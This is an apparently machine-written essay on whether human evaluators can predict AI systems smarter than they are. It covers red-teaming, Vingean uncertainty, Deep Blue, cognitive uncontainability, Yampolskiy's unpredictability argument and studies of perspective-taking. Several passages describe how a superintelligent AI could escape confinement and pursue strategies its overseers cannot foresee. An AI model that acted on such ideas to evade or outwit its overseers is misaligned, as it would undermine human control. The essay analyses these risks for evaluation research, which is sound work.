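# Can human evaluators predict AI systems that are smarter than they are?

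## The question and the ideas it rests on

AI evaluation means finding out what an AI system can do and how it is likely to behave. AI companies, government institutes and independent groups do it, usually before a company releases a new model and sometimes long afterwards. Much of the work is measurement, but some of it requires imagination, because someone has to think of a danger before anyone can test for it.

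Imagining what an AI system will do gets harder as systems improve. Evaluators may rely on the nearest example of high intelligence, a human being, and picture a person who works faster, remembers more and never sleeps. If the system thinks in ways that people do not, that picture is incomplete. Evidence can settle, at least in part, whether evaluators make this mistake and how it affects their predictions.

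### Who has to imagine what

Evaluators, broadly, are people who judge what an AI system can do or is likely to do. They include red-teamers, capability evaluators and forecasters. Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. It began as a strategic exercise in adversarial thinking, according to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), and its framing in AI still comes largely from those roots.

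Red-teaming's origins show in the roles testers play. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), red-teamers at outsourcing firms described a security job in which they stand in for malicious people; one spoke of "simulating adversarial hackers". Employees of technology companies described a looser job, closer to judging how a system responds and how people are affected. A human tester can play a hacker fairly well because hackers are human, but that reasoning does not apply when the possible source of harm is the AI system itself, pursuing a task in a way its makers did not want. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) builds the exercise around hypotheticals about whether the system works for people's interests and whether it could work against them, and testers have no natural point at which to stop investigating the second.

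Practitioners know that experts overlook things. *Reality Check* (2025) describes one remedy, public red-teaming, in which members of the public try out a system and find "off-label" uses, or failures in other languages and cultures, that specialists may not anticipate. This brings in more kinds of human imagination, but it is less clear that it helps with ideas that no human would think of.

Capability evaluators give a model tasks and score the results, and developers may have to act on the scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares the safety frameworks that many leading developers have adopted. Under one rule from these frameworks, a developer must tighten security, control deployment and monitor use in real time if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In 2025, several developers announced that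 new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a model to be over a threshold. They added safeguards as a precaution.

Here evaluators do most of the imagining when they choose the tasks. They decide which abilities would be dangerous and what those abilities would look like in a test. They also have to do the elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. The report describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and real-world performance, in which models often do better under controlled conditions than outside them. This gap is not in itself a sign that evaluators are missing hidden strengths.

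Forecasters have the least evidence, because they estimate what AI will be able to do in some future year and can't test systems that don't exist yet. They work from trends, analogies, and their idea of what those systems will be like.

### Fast minds and better minds

The suspicion that this picture is usually wrong goes back at least to *Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper that the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within about thirty years. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine such machines, examine their results and use them safely, but Vinge thought confinement was hopeless. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly than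 they do. He thought the prisoner would surely find a way out within some years of their own time, each of which would last about half a minute for the masters.

Vinge called this "fast thinking" kind of machine weakly superhuman. A strongly superhuman machine would be more than a human-equivalent mind running faster. Vinge admitted that it was hard to say what such a machine would be like, but he asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any ..." The expected answer is no, because the dog would only have more dog thoughts, and a very fast human might likewise remain below a mind of a better kind. Vinge added that many speculations about superintelligence seem to rest on the weak model, and he believed that the best guesses would come from thinking about the strong one.

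He gave no evidence for that remark. It is also a little awkward for his own argument, since the locked house is itself a speculation based on the weak model. The argument still holds because it only sets a minimum. If even a speeded-up person would get out, a stronger mind would too, however it thinks. The mistake is to treat the weak model as complete, check every door and window that a person would try, and conclude that the house is secure.

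In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outstrip any current cognitive system across many very general domains, according to the definition that Leo and Pablo take from the book in *Collective superintelligence*. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. *Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, explains that being qualitatively more intelligent means being able to carry out intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, without necessarily being better or faster at the things humans can do. A test made up entirely of tasks humans can do could therefore miss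 what sets such a system apart.

Bostrom thought that each form could eventually lead to the others, so the differences may not matter in the long run. They do matter for prediction, because the effects of greater speed are easier to calculate than those of better thinking. The reading-group summary gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, and ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner, but it is not obvious what multiplying someone's quality of thought by ten would mean. In a piece for the online magazine Edge, Bostrom wrote that the qualitative advantages of machines, though harder to predict, may matter more than processing power and memory.

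In the sped-up-human model of AI, an AI system is a human mind with more speed, memory or copies but the same ways of thinking. A qualitatively smarter system can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, however much time they have.

The words "in practice" are needed for a reason Bostrom gave in a 1997 mailing-list message, *Genius dogs*. A person with enough paper, time and patience can carry out by rote any computation that a machine can. So a fast enough human with the right program to follow could do whatever a superintelligence does. Bostrom argued that poodles could too. He imagined training twenty of them to push a paw in response to coloured lights, then uploading their brains to an enormous computer, where they run up and down a virtual tape that carries the instructions. The most common response counts as the output, and any dog that disagrees gets a virtual electric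 shock.

It is a joke, but the logic holds, so the distinction between fast and smart is a practical one, which is the kind that matters to an evaluator. No poodle understands the program, and a person who worked through an AI system's computation with a pencil would likewise just be running the system very slowly. They wouldn't learn its answer before the computation produced it.

A commenter replying to DragonGod in *why do people think humans are stupid* raised a different objection, that the contrast between quantitative and qualitative advantages is a distraction because an AI powerful enough to destroy humanity would be just as deadly if its advantage were only quantitative. That seems right about danger, but the distinction matters for prediction. Testers can partly make up for an opponent's speed by starting early and spending months on what the opponent will do in an hour, but extra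 time does not help them predict a move that depends on an idea they are unable to have.

### A country of geniuses

The sped-up-human model is easy to find in current writing. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It has every interface available to a person working remotely and carries out tasks lasting days or weeks as a smart employee would. Millions of copies run at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed and can collaborate the way humans do. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He includes better thinking as well as faster thinking, but he measures everything in human units such as the prizewinner, the employee and the country.

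He uses the picture to estimate how much good such a system could do within five to ten years if things go well. For biology, he guesses that it would make major discoveries at least ten times as frequent, and so deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in that time. To make the guess concrete, he considers what humans could do unaided in the next hundred years and compresses that progress into the shorter period. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, so he includes another doubling, to 150. He doesn't simply multiply the rate of progress by the system's speed, because cells and animals live at their own pace and experiments have to follow one another. For the same reasons, he is very sceptical of getting a hundred years of progress in one.

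Comparing AI systems with humans works tolerably well for Amodei's purpose, which is to estimate an amount of progress. His estimate could be about right even if the systems used methods that no biologist would. AlphaFold, the protein-structure program he offers as proof of principle, doesn't work like a sped-up biologist. The comparison is less useful to a red-teamer, who needs to predict which methods a system would use.

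In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei used the same picture to discuss risks. He asks the reader to imagine being a national security adviser when 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027. He grants that the analogy is imperfect, since the geniuses might be anything from obedient to "strange and alien in their motivations". This caveat concerns their motivations and leaves open how they think. Elsewhere in the essay he insists that AI behaviour is very hard to predict from first principles, so the metaphor is probably not his whole view. A person's metaphor is weak evidence of how they would test a model.

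### Four things to predict

"Predicting an AI system" can mean several things. In Vinge's example, the guards outside could try to predict the captive's actions, such as which way out it will take and when. They could try to predict only its success, meaning whether it will escape. They could try to predict its abilities, such as whether it can forge a letter or persuade a guard. Finally, if someone showed them the captive's plan, they might or might not recognise that it would work.

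People can do well at one of these and badly at another. Vinge was sure that the captive would escape but did not say how. Being unsure what a smarter agent will do while being fairly sure that it will succeed is now called Vingean uncertainty. Knowing an agent's abilities also does not tell people what it will do. Guards who know that the captive can forge a letter still do not know whom it will write to. Recognition is easier in one respect, because people do not have to think of the plan themselves. A good deal of human oversight relies on it, as when a reviewer approves or rejects code they could never have written. If people also fail at recognition, seeing the plan in advance does not protect them.

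Red-teamers mostly need to predict an AI system's actions. Capability evaluators need to predict its abilities, and forecasters need to predict both its abilities and whether it will succeed. A good forecasting record therefore doesn't prove that someone would be a good red-teamer.

### Three signs of the mistake

If evaluators really do carry a fast human around in their heads, it should show in their errors.

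We would expect human evaluators to judge how hard a task is for an AI by how hard it is for a person. They would predict failure on tasks that experts struggle with and success on tasks that children can do, and they would be wrong most often on tasks whose difficulty differs between people and AI. To test this, researchers have to measure how hard the same tasks are for both. *On the Perception of Difficulty* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2023) found that earlier work had estimated the two difficulties separately and had not adequately examined how they differ. It proposed an experiment that would compare people and AI on equal terms.

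They should also expect abilities to go together in machines as they do in people. Someone who can prove theorems can nearly always add up a bill, and an evaluator who assumes the same of machines will take one impressive performance as a guarantee of others. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls AI abilities "jagged", meaning that they vary widely from task to task. Participants in the experiment reported in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) expected an AI agent's different abilities to correlate highly, even after they had seen evidence to the contrary. This is consistent with the idea that people expect AI abilities to follow the human pattern, but it doesn't establish it, because someone who believes that some agents are good all round and others poor would give the same answers without having humans in mind.

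Testers should also miss methods that no human would use. This sign is the hardest to check, because it requires comparing the methods testers thought of beforehand with the ones the system used. Not every miss counts, since testers also overlook things when they are rushed or short of money. If a system breaks in using a method that any human attacker would have tried, the testers were careless, and their miss is not evidence that the system thinks in unfamiliar ways.

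Ordinary underestimation is a different error from treating AI as a sped-up human. A forecaster who extends the trend in past test scores at too shallow a slope may predict for 2030 something that arrives in 2026, without using humans as a guide at all. Another may understand how AI systems differ from people and still go wrong by expecting funding to run out. Signs of the sped-up-human model can also appear without underestimation. The participants who expected AI abilities to go together also tended to overestimate the AI agents relative to themselves. Repeated forecasts that were too low therefore count against the sped-up-human model only if the errors are concentrated where humans and machines differ in what they find hard, in which abilities go together, or in how they do a task.

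## Theory: what can be known about an agent smarter than oneself

If no human could have predicted what a smarter agent did, evaluators would have missed it however they pictured the agent. Blaming an error on the sped-up-human model therefore requires knowing whether anyone could have avoided it. According to an old argument, some prediction errors are unavoidable.

Vinge ran into this problem when he tried to write something close to a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, opens with this anecdote and then explains the reasoning behind it.

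### Copying a better player

The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, according to *Chess and Informatics*.

1. Suppose that someone can predict, in any position, exactly which move Deep Blue would make.
2. That person can sit down at a board and, at every turn, play the move they predict.
3. Their moves will then be Deep Blue's moves, so they will play as well as Deep Blue.
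4. Anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue therefore cannot predict all of its moves.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. For example, someone who writes a superhuman chess program cannot predict its exact moves without a machine's help.

The argument applies only to skill at making choices, because a predictor can copy an agent's choices but not its other abilities. A spectator who foresaw every stride of a sprinter would not run any faster. The argument also rules out only perfect prediction. A weak player could predict most of Deep Blue's moves correctly, play the predicted moves, and still lose if the few wrong ones were bad enough.

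### The result without the moves

Deep Blue's programmers did know in advance that it would try to win. Arbital adds that as people come to think a program is more intelligent, they become less sure of its moves and more confident about the result, which are the two halves of Vingean uncertainty.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had described the same state of mind in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, and he would guess the next move of either by naming whatever looked best to him. His belief that Kasparov is the better player changes only his prediction of the result. He compares this to riding to the airport with a friend who is driving through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident that the car will reach the airport.

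One commenter on that essay saw nothing strange in this. A person who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature indefinitely without knowing when the heating will come on, because the thermostat turns the heating on and off to keep the room at that temperature. This seems right. To predict that they will reach the airport, the passenger has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there and knows the city. If the friend secretly wants to go to the beach, the passenger's confidence in his driving is no reason to expect that they will reach the airport.

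The rules of chess determine what a player is trying to do, but evaluators often don't know what an AI system is aiming at, and that may be what they want to find out. Arbital describes a partial remedy. People who found a giant alien machine might recognise superconducting cables as an efficient way to move electricity, and conclude that someone intelligent had designed it, without knowing its purpose. This reasoning relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will want many of the same means, such as energy. It gives evaluators some things to look for when they don't know the goal, but it is much less informative than knowing who will win a chess game.

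### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Someone can be unable to predict any of a chess player's moves and still be confident about the outcome of the game. Arbital explains this with a thought experiment in which a spectator assigns a probability to every legal move at each of Deep Blue's turns. The spectator doesn't need to know much chess for these probabilities to be well calibrated. With twenty legal moves and no idea which is best, the spectator can give each one 5%, and over many turns, moves given 5% will be played about 5% of the time.

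RandomBlue is an imaginary player that picks each move at random, using the probabilities the spectator assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves. In any single position, the spectator has the same expectations about either player's next move. But they expect Deep Blue to win the game, while they expect to beat RandomBlue themselves.

A simplified case shows how both can be reasonable. Suppose two moves look equally good to the spectator, who gives each 50%, but one of them loses. Deep Blue will nearly always recognize and avoid the losing move, while RandomBlue will play it half the time. After ten such positions, RandomBlue has about a one in a thousand chance of having avoided every losing move. The spectator gives each move 50% because they can't tell which is good. They know that Deep Blue can tell, but the list of probabilities doesn't include this knowledge. Someone with unlimited computing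 power could work out every continuation and would have no gap between their beliefs about moves and about results.

The spectator should also react in opposite ways to surprising moves from the two players. When RandomBlue makes a move the spectator thought unlikely, it has probably drawn a bad one, and the spectator expects to beat it sooner. When Deep Blue makes such a move, it has rated that move above all the others, including the one the spectator thought best. The move is probably better than it looks, so the spectator should expect the game to go worse.

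Evaluators should be careful about applying this rule to AI systems in general. The spectator trusts Deep Blue because of its record at one game. When a system's abilities vary widely from task to task, an odd step may be an excellent idea or a blunder. Evaluators can best judge which it is from the system's past performance on that kind of task, but they may have none to go by when the kind of task is new.

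### Numbers for a chess game

Chess ratings make it possible to calculate how far apart the two kinds of prediction can be. In the Elo system, each player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings gives the stronger player's expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If the players are equally rated, d is 0 and the expected score is 0.5. If d is 400, the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 91%. If d is 800, roughly the gap between a good club player and a world champion, 10^(−800/400) is 0.01, so the expected score is 1/1.01, or about 99%.

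So the club player can forecast the result almost perfectly from one number. Now suppose that the same player tries to predict the champion's moves, sees the true position before each guess, and is right half the time. The chance of getting all 40 moves of a game right is 0.5 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about one in a trillion. Being right more often helps more slowly than one might expect:

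| Right on each move | Chance of getting all 40 right |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in 1.1 trillion |
| 80% | about 1 in 7,500 |
| 90% | about 1 in 68 |
| 95% | about 1 in 8 |
| 99% | about 2 in 3 |

These figures treat each guess as independent, which is not quite true because some games are easier to follow than others, but this hardly affects the comparison. Error in the rating gap, d, is a bigger concern, because chess players earn their ratings over many games and a new AI system has no such history. An evaluator who believes d is 0 when it is really 400 will expect an even contest and see the system take 91% of the points.

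Even a high rate of correct guesses can mislead. A spectator who predicts 38 of a chess champion's 40 moves is 95% accurate, but may have missed the sacrifice and the quiet move behind it that won the game. Many other moves are easy to guess because the player has hardly any choice, as when they must take back a piece. In *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan's "main principle" for comparing a player's moves with a computer's is that agreement on a move that clearly stands out means much less than agreement on one of many nearly equal moves. He therefore bases the probability of each move on its value relative to the alternatives and on the player's rating.

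This makes average accuracy a poor measure for red-teaming. In a 40-step task, an AI agent might spend 38 steps opening files and running routine tests, and do something harmful in the other two. A tester who predicted only the routine steps would score 95% but miss the harmful behavior they were looking for. Weighting each step by how much depends on it would be better, but choosing the weights in advance may be nearly as hard as making the prediction.

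### Options that people cannot imagine

A chess spectator can list the legal moves, but outside games people often can't list the options. *Rich domain*, a short entry on the AI Alignment Forum, defines a domain as rich, relative to human intelligence, to the extent that it meets two conditions. Its options are too numerous and too irregularly arranged for people to find all the best strategies, and people don't understand its workings well enough to easily rule out that an event could happen or that an agent could reach a goal.

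The entry orders its examples from tic-tac-toe as a pure game, through chess and Go, to tic-tac-toe in the real world, the human brain, the internet and the world as a whole. Real-world tic-tac-toe comes after Go because it involves a human opponent in a physical room. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists other ways to win an actual game of chess, including annoying the opponent, bribing them with candy, switching pieces while they look away and sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. Most people could think of these if asked, but a person who has settled on "chess" as the domain doesn't look for them.

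An agent is cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the example of a strong chess program playing a novice. The program is uncontainable on the board, where the novice cannot foresee how they will lose, but easy to contain in the wider world, because the novice knows that it won't reach out and tip the board over.

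Strong cognitive uncontainability is worse, because the agent knows facts that people don't and can use them to form plans that people would not expect to work even if they saw them beforehand. Yudkowsky imagines someone in the eleventh century trying to cool a house. They might not think of running cold river water over some of the surfaces, but they could see why it would help if an adviser suggested it. They could not tell from a sketch that an air conditioner would cool the house, because they would not know the physics that makes it work.

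The example assumes that nobody runs the air conditioner or explains it to the householder. A demonstration or an explanation could soon convince the householder that it cools the air. Evaluators can sometimes run a system's plan in a safe copy of the real setting, and they can ask the system to explain the plan. But the copy may leave out a feature that the plan depends on, and the explanation is useful only if it is true.

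Strong uncontainability also makes it hard to set a ceiling on what an agent could achieve. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives the example of people in the tenth century using their own understanding of the world to work out the limits of twentieth-century technology. They would presumably have set those limits far too low. The entry counts human psychology among the rich domains, so an agent might discover things people don't know about psychology as well as about physics or engineering.

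None of this requires the agent to be smarter than people overall. An AI system may be less competent than a human and still search a part of a rich domain that humans handle badly, and Yudkowsky thinks that most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this description. *Rich domain* mentions one in which an evolutionary algorithm, which improves designs by repeated variation and selection, used transistors to form a radio when it needed a clock circuit. The algorithm had little or no general intelligence, but it tried arrangements that an engineer would not have tried.

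A weaker agent can be unpredictable because it considers different options than people do. The imitation argument does not cover this case, since someone who predicted a weaker agent's moves would gain nothing by copying them. AI systems can therefore surprise evaluators long before outperforming them, so a surprise is not in itself a sign of superior intelligence.

### Ways around the argument

In a simple, closed domain, people can predict the outcome however clever the opponent is. Even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, because that person can play perfectly too. Arbital describes a less obvious case, in which a problem has one excellent solution that no search can find in practice and all the others are equally poor. Extra intelligence may then not improve the result. To rely on either exception, an evaluator has to be sure that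 the domain is closed, which depends on the surroundings as well as the rules, as the bribed chess player shows.

The imitation argument also assumes that the predictor works under the same conditions as the player, including the same time limits. A person who has a week for each move may find what a stronger player finds in a minute, and so could predict that player without being able to beat them in a live game. Testers can therefore partly make up for an opponent's speed by starting early.

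Evaluators can also run the program itself. A reader of *Vinge's Principle* objected, in the spirit of Bostrom's tape-running poodles, that anyone could work out Deep Blue's moves on paper. This is hopeless by hand but easy with a second computer. Testing an AI system before release is much the same, since evaluators run it and see what it does with the inputs they give it. To learn what it will do elsewhere, they need inputs like the ones it will receive there, so they have to imagine its circumstances instead of its moves.

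In other cases, people can check an answer that they could not easily have found. Most people would need a while to find the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 times 97 equals 8,051. When checking is this much easier than finding, a person can supervise an agent without predicting it, by verifying its answer before using it. This applies to the river water example but not to the air conditioner. The checker has to know the relevant rules, and strong uncontainability means not knowing them.

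Finally, predictions need not be exact. A prediction that a move has a 60% chance of being played is useful if moves given that chance are played about 60% of the time. The imitation argument does not rule out a weak player predicting better than chance, or much better with practice and a record of past games.

### Yampolskiy's impossibility claim

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the most ambitious version of the argument. He sets out to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, they could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

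This is the imitation argument again, so the same exceptions apply. The weakest step is from "makes the same decisions" to "is as smart", since the poodles could make the same decisions too. Yampolskiy accepts some of the limits himself, writing that his result does not rule out better-than-random statistical prediction and that people can typically predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the steps. He suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the agent, but he gives no data to support this.

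Yampolskiy also cites results from computer science. One is Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility, which is that the only way to learn what some complex programs will do is to run them. But he also quotes work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible processes become predictable when described without the small details. Another result is Rice's theorem, which is that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour. People can still prove such things about particular programs.

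Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible, though people can still aim for safer AI. This does not follow from the proof alone. The chess novice cannot predict any of the program's moves but is perfectly safe from it. To conclude that nobody can be sure a system is safe because nobody can predict its every action, one has to add that some of the unpredictable actions may be harmful and that nothing else rules them out. This is quite likely true in rich domains, but the evidence for it has to come from the particular domain and system.

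Bostrom had objected to stronger claims of this kind in 1998. In his contribution to the *comments on Vinge's Singularity*, he called unpredictability "a very strong claim", because it implies that such knowledge is impossible to get, and he thought it tended to create a mental block. He expected economic rationality to make some behaviour of competing agents predictable. He also thought a superintelligence's values would largely determine what the world would look like, so people could predict a good deal by working out what values its makers would give it. He acknowledged that a serious mistake could produce a system with unintended values. Red-teamers test for that mistake, so they most need predictions in the case where Bostrom's method is weakest.

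Physics may provide firmer limits. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people understand the physics of energy production so well that a superintelligence would build only things humans had at least considered. This is plausible for power stations. It would be surprising if the conservation of energy turned out to be wrong, although someone who takes the tenth-century comparison seriously will reply that people in every age have thought they knew the main rules. People have no comparable laws for persuasion or computer security.

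### Whether any mind is out of reach

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded quantum computing, rejects the idea that other minds could be qualitatively beyond ours. If he is right, the sped-up-human model is correct in principle. Deutsch gives one argument about hardware and another about concepts in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*.

David Deutsch argues that a brain is a universal computer, able to run any program that any other computer can run, apart from limits of speed and memory. He thinks people can overcome those limits, since the technology that makes an AI fast could also speed up human thought. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes a passage in which he notes that people have long extended their minds with pencil and paper. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some beings might grasp concepts that humans can't, as humans grasp quantum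 mechanics and apes do not. Deutsch replies that any special brain hardware for such concepts could only be another computer, so an artificial device could do the same job, and a person fitted with one would have the concept. He therefore considers humans "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any mind can.

Deutsch grants that practical limits exist. For example, a person could not solve some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, within the age of the universe. Patel doubted that people could so easily expand the speed and memory of their brains. He also asked whether the fifth or more of Americans who score at the lowest level in a national literacy survey could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that what they lack is knowledge and culture, which they could acquire. He compared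 them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he won't go through the process of learning it.

That comparison supports the opposing view more than Deutsch seems to notice. The man is no use to someone who needs a Mandarin interpreter, whether he is unable to learn the language or just never will. Evaluators likewise have to work with their present abilities, and usually have only weeks to finish. A reader replying in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* adds that he could build an enormous computer that simulated a human down to the smallest physical scale and still not understand the human in the ordinary sense. In the same way, no one could understand a theory too long to hold in mind.

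Deutsch's view may well be true, but it concerns what people can understand once they have an explanation and time to absorb it. The eleventh-century householder could have learned how an air conditioner works, but that doesn't mean he could have predicted one.

### Limits on the smarter agent

A smarter agent also has to predict the world it acts in, and if nobody can do that very far ahead, its intelligence may give it less of an advantage than the chess examples suggest. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, quotes a version of this argument from the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence, in which small uncertainties accumulate as one looks further ahead, until more computing power no longer helps.

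*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates how quickly uncertainty about the ball's position grows. Each time the ball strikes one of the round disks on the table, the uncertainty grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces it has grown by 5^12, or roughly 244 million times, so an initial error the width of an atom has become as large as the disks. A more intelligent predictor could not avoid this by reasoning better, and measuring the ball's initial position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces.

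An agent may be able to control a system that it cannot predict. Heninger himself notes that professional pinball players avoid the chaotic parts of the table by catching the ball on the flippers and sending it up ramps that return it safely. One reply to *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* quotes the writer Gwern as saying that these players can go for days without losing a ball, until they are too tired to continue. Another reply lists ways to get a high score that require no skill at pinball, such as opening the back of the machine or gluing false numbers over the display.

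*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that the argument would also rule out human planning, since people live in the same chaotic world. Chaos can protect people from a smarter agent only if they have already found nearly all the regularities. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come close to saying this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, where they write that many areas have a high "irreducible error" and that human performance in them is already near the limit (quoted in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, 2026).

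That later essay replies that predicting protein structures once looked like such a limit. Human methods had stalled at about 40% accuracy, and AlphaFold reached about 90%. Sotala cites forecasting as evidence that ordinary human performance is below the ceiling too. In a tournament on world events, the forecasters with the best records, called superforecasters, were as accurate 300 days ahead as other participants were 100 days ahead. Neither example shows how much better than the best humans it is possible to be in a particular field, and this probably varies a great deal between fields.

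Under Vingean uncertainty, evaluators can be confident about the outcome even when they can't predict the agent's moves, but an unpredictable world weakens that confidence. Chess contains no luck, so a large gap in skill nearly guarantees the result. Sotala cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein on poker and warfare, where good moves reliably improve the chances but the outcome stays uncertain. Even a much smarter agent would lose some hands of poker. If it understood this, it would presumably prefer plans that don't depend on luck, as the pinball professionals do, and evaluators could reasonably look at those plans first.

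## Psychology experiments: how people predict other people, including more expert ones

In theory, people can predict a smarter agent better than chance, so a lot depends on how they go about it. Psychologists have studied how people work out what someone else knows, thinks or will do, and in a few experiments the other person was better at the task than the person judging them. Nearly all of this research is about human minds, which are easier to predict than AI systems in at least one way, because the person predicting can use their own, similar mind as a guide.

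### Starting from oneself

*Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (Epley, Keysar and colleagues, 2004) proposed that people predict what someone else thinks by starting from their own view and adjusting it, a process called self-anchoring. Someone who wonders how a friend will take a remark first imagines how they would take it themselves. They then adjust that answer for the ways they know the friend is different, until it seems plausible. Because they start from their own view and stop at the first plausible answer, their prediction is usually too close to that view.

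The researchers tested the idea with answering-machine messages. In one, Tom tells his friend Steve about a comedian, saying "you have to see him yourself to believe how hilarious he really is". Students first read either that Tom had loved the show or that he had hated it, so the same words seemed sincere or sarcastic to them. Some then judged what Tom meant, and others predicted what Steve would think he meant, given that Steve didn't know how Tom's evening had gone. On a scale from −1 (sincere) to 1 (sarcastic), judgments of Tom's meaning differed by 1.13 between the two kinds of story. Predictions about Steve should not have differed, but they differed by 0.61, so the students had corrected for a little under half of the effect of their extra knowledge.

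People projected their own knowledge onto others less when they had more time or a prize for accuracy. Students given three seconds to answer expected the listener to hear sarcasm 66% of the time after a bad-evening story and 28% after a good one. Students who took their time answered 50% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. In another experiment, people who knew which cup held Coke and which held Pepsi estimated that 65% of uninformed tasters could tell them apart. When the best estimate would win a $50 gift certificate, the estimate was 54%, closer to the true figure of 50%. The bias also varies with the task, and *The unreliability of egocentric bias across self–other and memory–belief distinctions* reports that one standard laboratory test does not produce it reliably.

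People can therefore correct for self-anchoring, at least when they know what to correct for. These participants knew exactly how they differed from the person they were predicting, who lacked one piece of information. An evaluator may know only that an AI system thinks differently in some way.

If Epley and colleagues are right about where people stop adjusting, this ignorance makes the error larger. People who know less about another mind find a wider range of answers plausible, so they reach a plausible one sooner. Suppose a programmer needs ten hours for a job and believes an AI system might take anything from one minute to five hours. If she works down from her own ten hours, she will stop near five. If she knew the system well enough to narrow the range to between one and ten minutes, the same habit would cause only a small error.

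People also start from human minds when they think about nonhuman things. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) gives three reasons why someone might attribute human traits to a nonhuman agent: knowledge about humans comes easily to mind and seems to apply, the person wants to explain what the agent is doing, and the person wants company. At least the first two apply to an evaluator puzzling over a model's odd output. According to Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, giving an object eyes or a voice can be enough to make people attribute human traits to it, so a language model's fluent conversation may have the same effect.

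Intelligence analysts use the term mirror-imaging for the error of assuming that a foreign government will see a situation and weigh its options as they would. *Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001), a review of research on forecasting decisions, describes how Britain and Argentina misread each other over the Falkland Islands. Britain blocked the sale of the islands' main company to an Argentine-backed consortium, apparently without foreseeing Argentina's response, and the Argentine generals then failed to foresee how Britain would respond to a military occupation. It is hard to tell whether either government assumed the other would reason as it did or just guessed badly.

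### Standing in someone else's shoes

The usual advice for avoiding mirror-imaging is to imagine being the other person, and most people believe this works. Eyal, Steffel and Epley described tests of understanding other people to 336 members of the public (*Perspective Mistaking*, 2018), and 68% predicted that test-takers who imagined being the other person would score higher.

In 25 experiments, Eyal and colleagues found no consistent evidence that imagining another person's perspective helps people understand that person more accurately. Participants tried to recognise emotions from faces, detect lies, and predict their spouses' preferences, among other tasks. Those told to take the other person's perspective relied less on their own, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate. Overall they did slightly worse, and they were sometimes more confident. Relying less on one's own view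 can reduce accuracy because that view is often a good guide to someone similar. In an older experiment that Eyal and colleagues cite, married people would have predicted their spouses' preferences better if they had simply given their own. Eyal and colleagues found that talking to the other person did improve accuracy.

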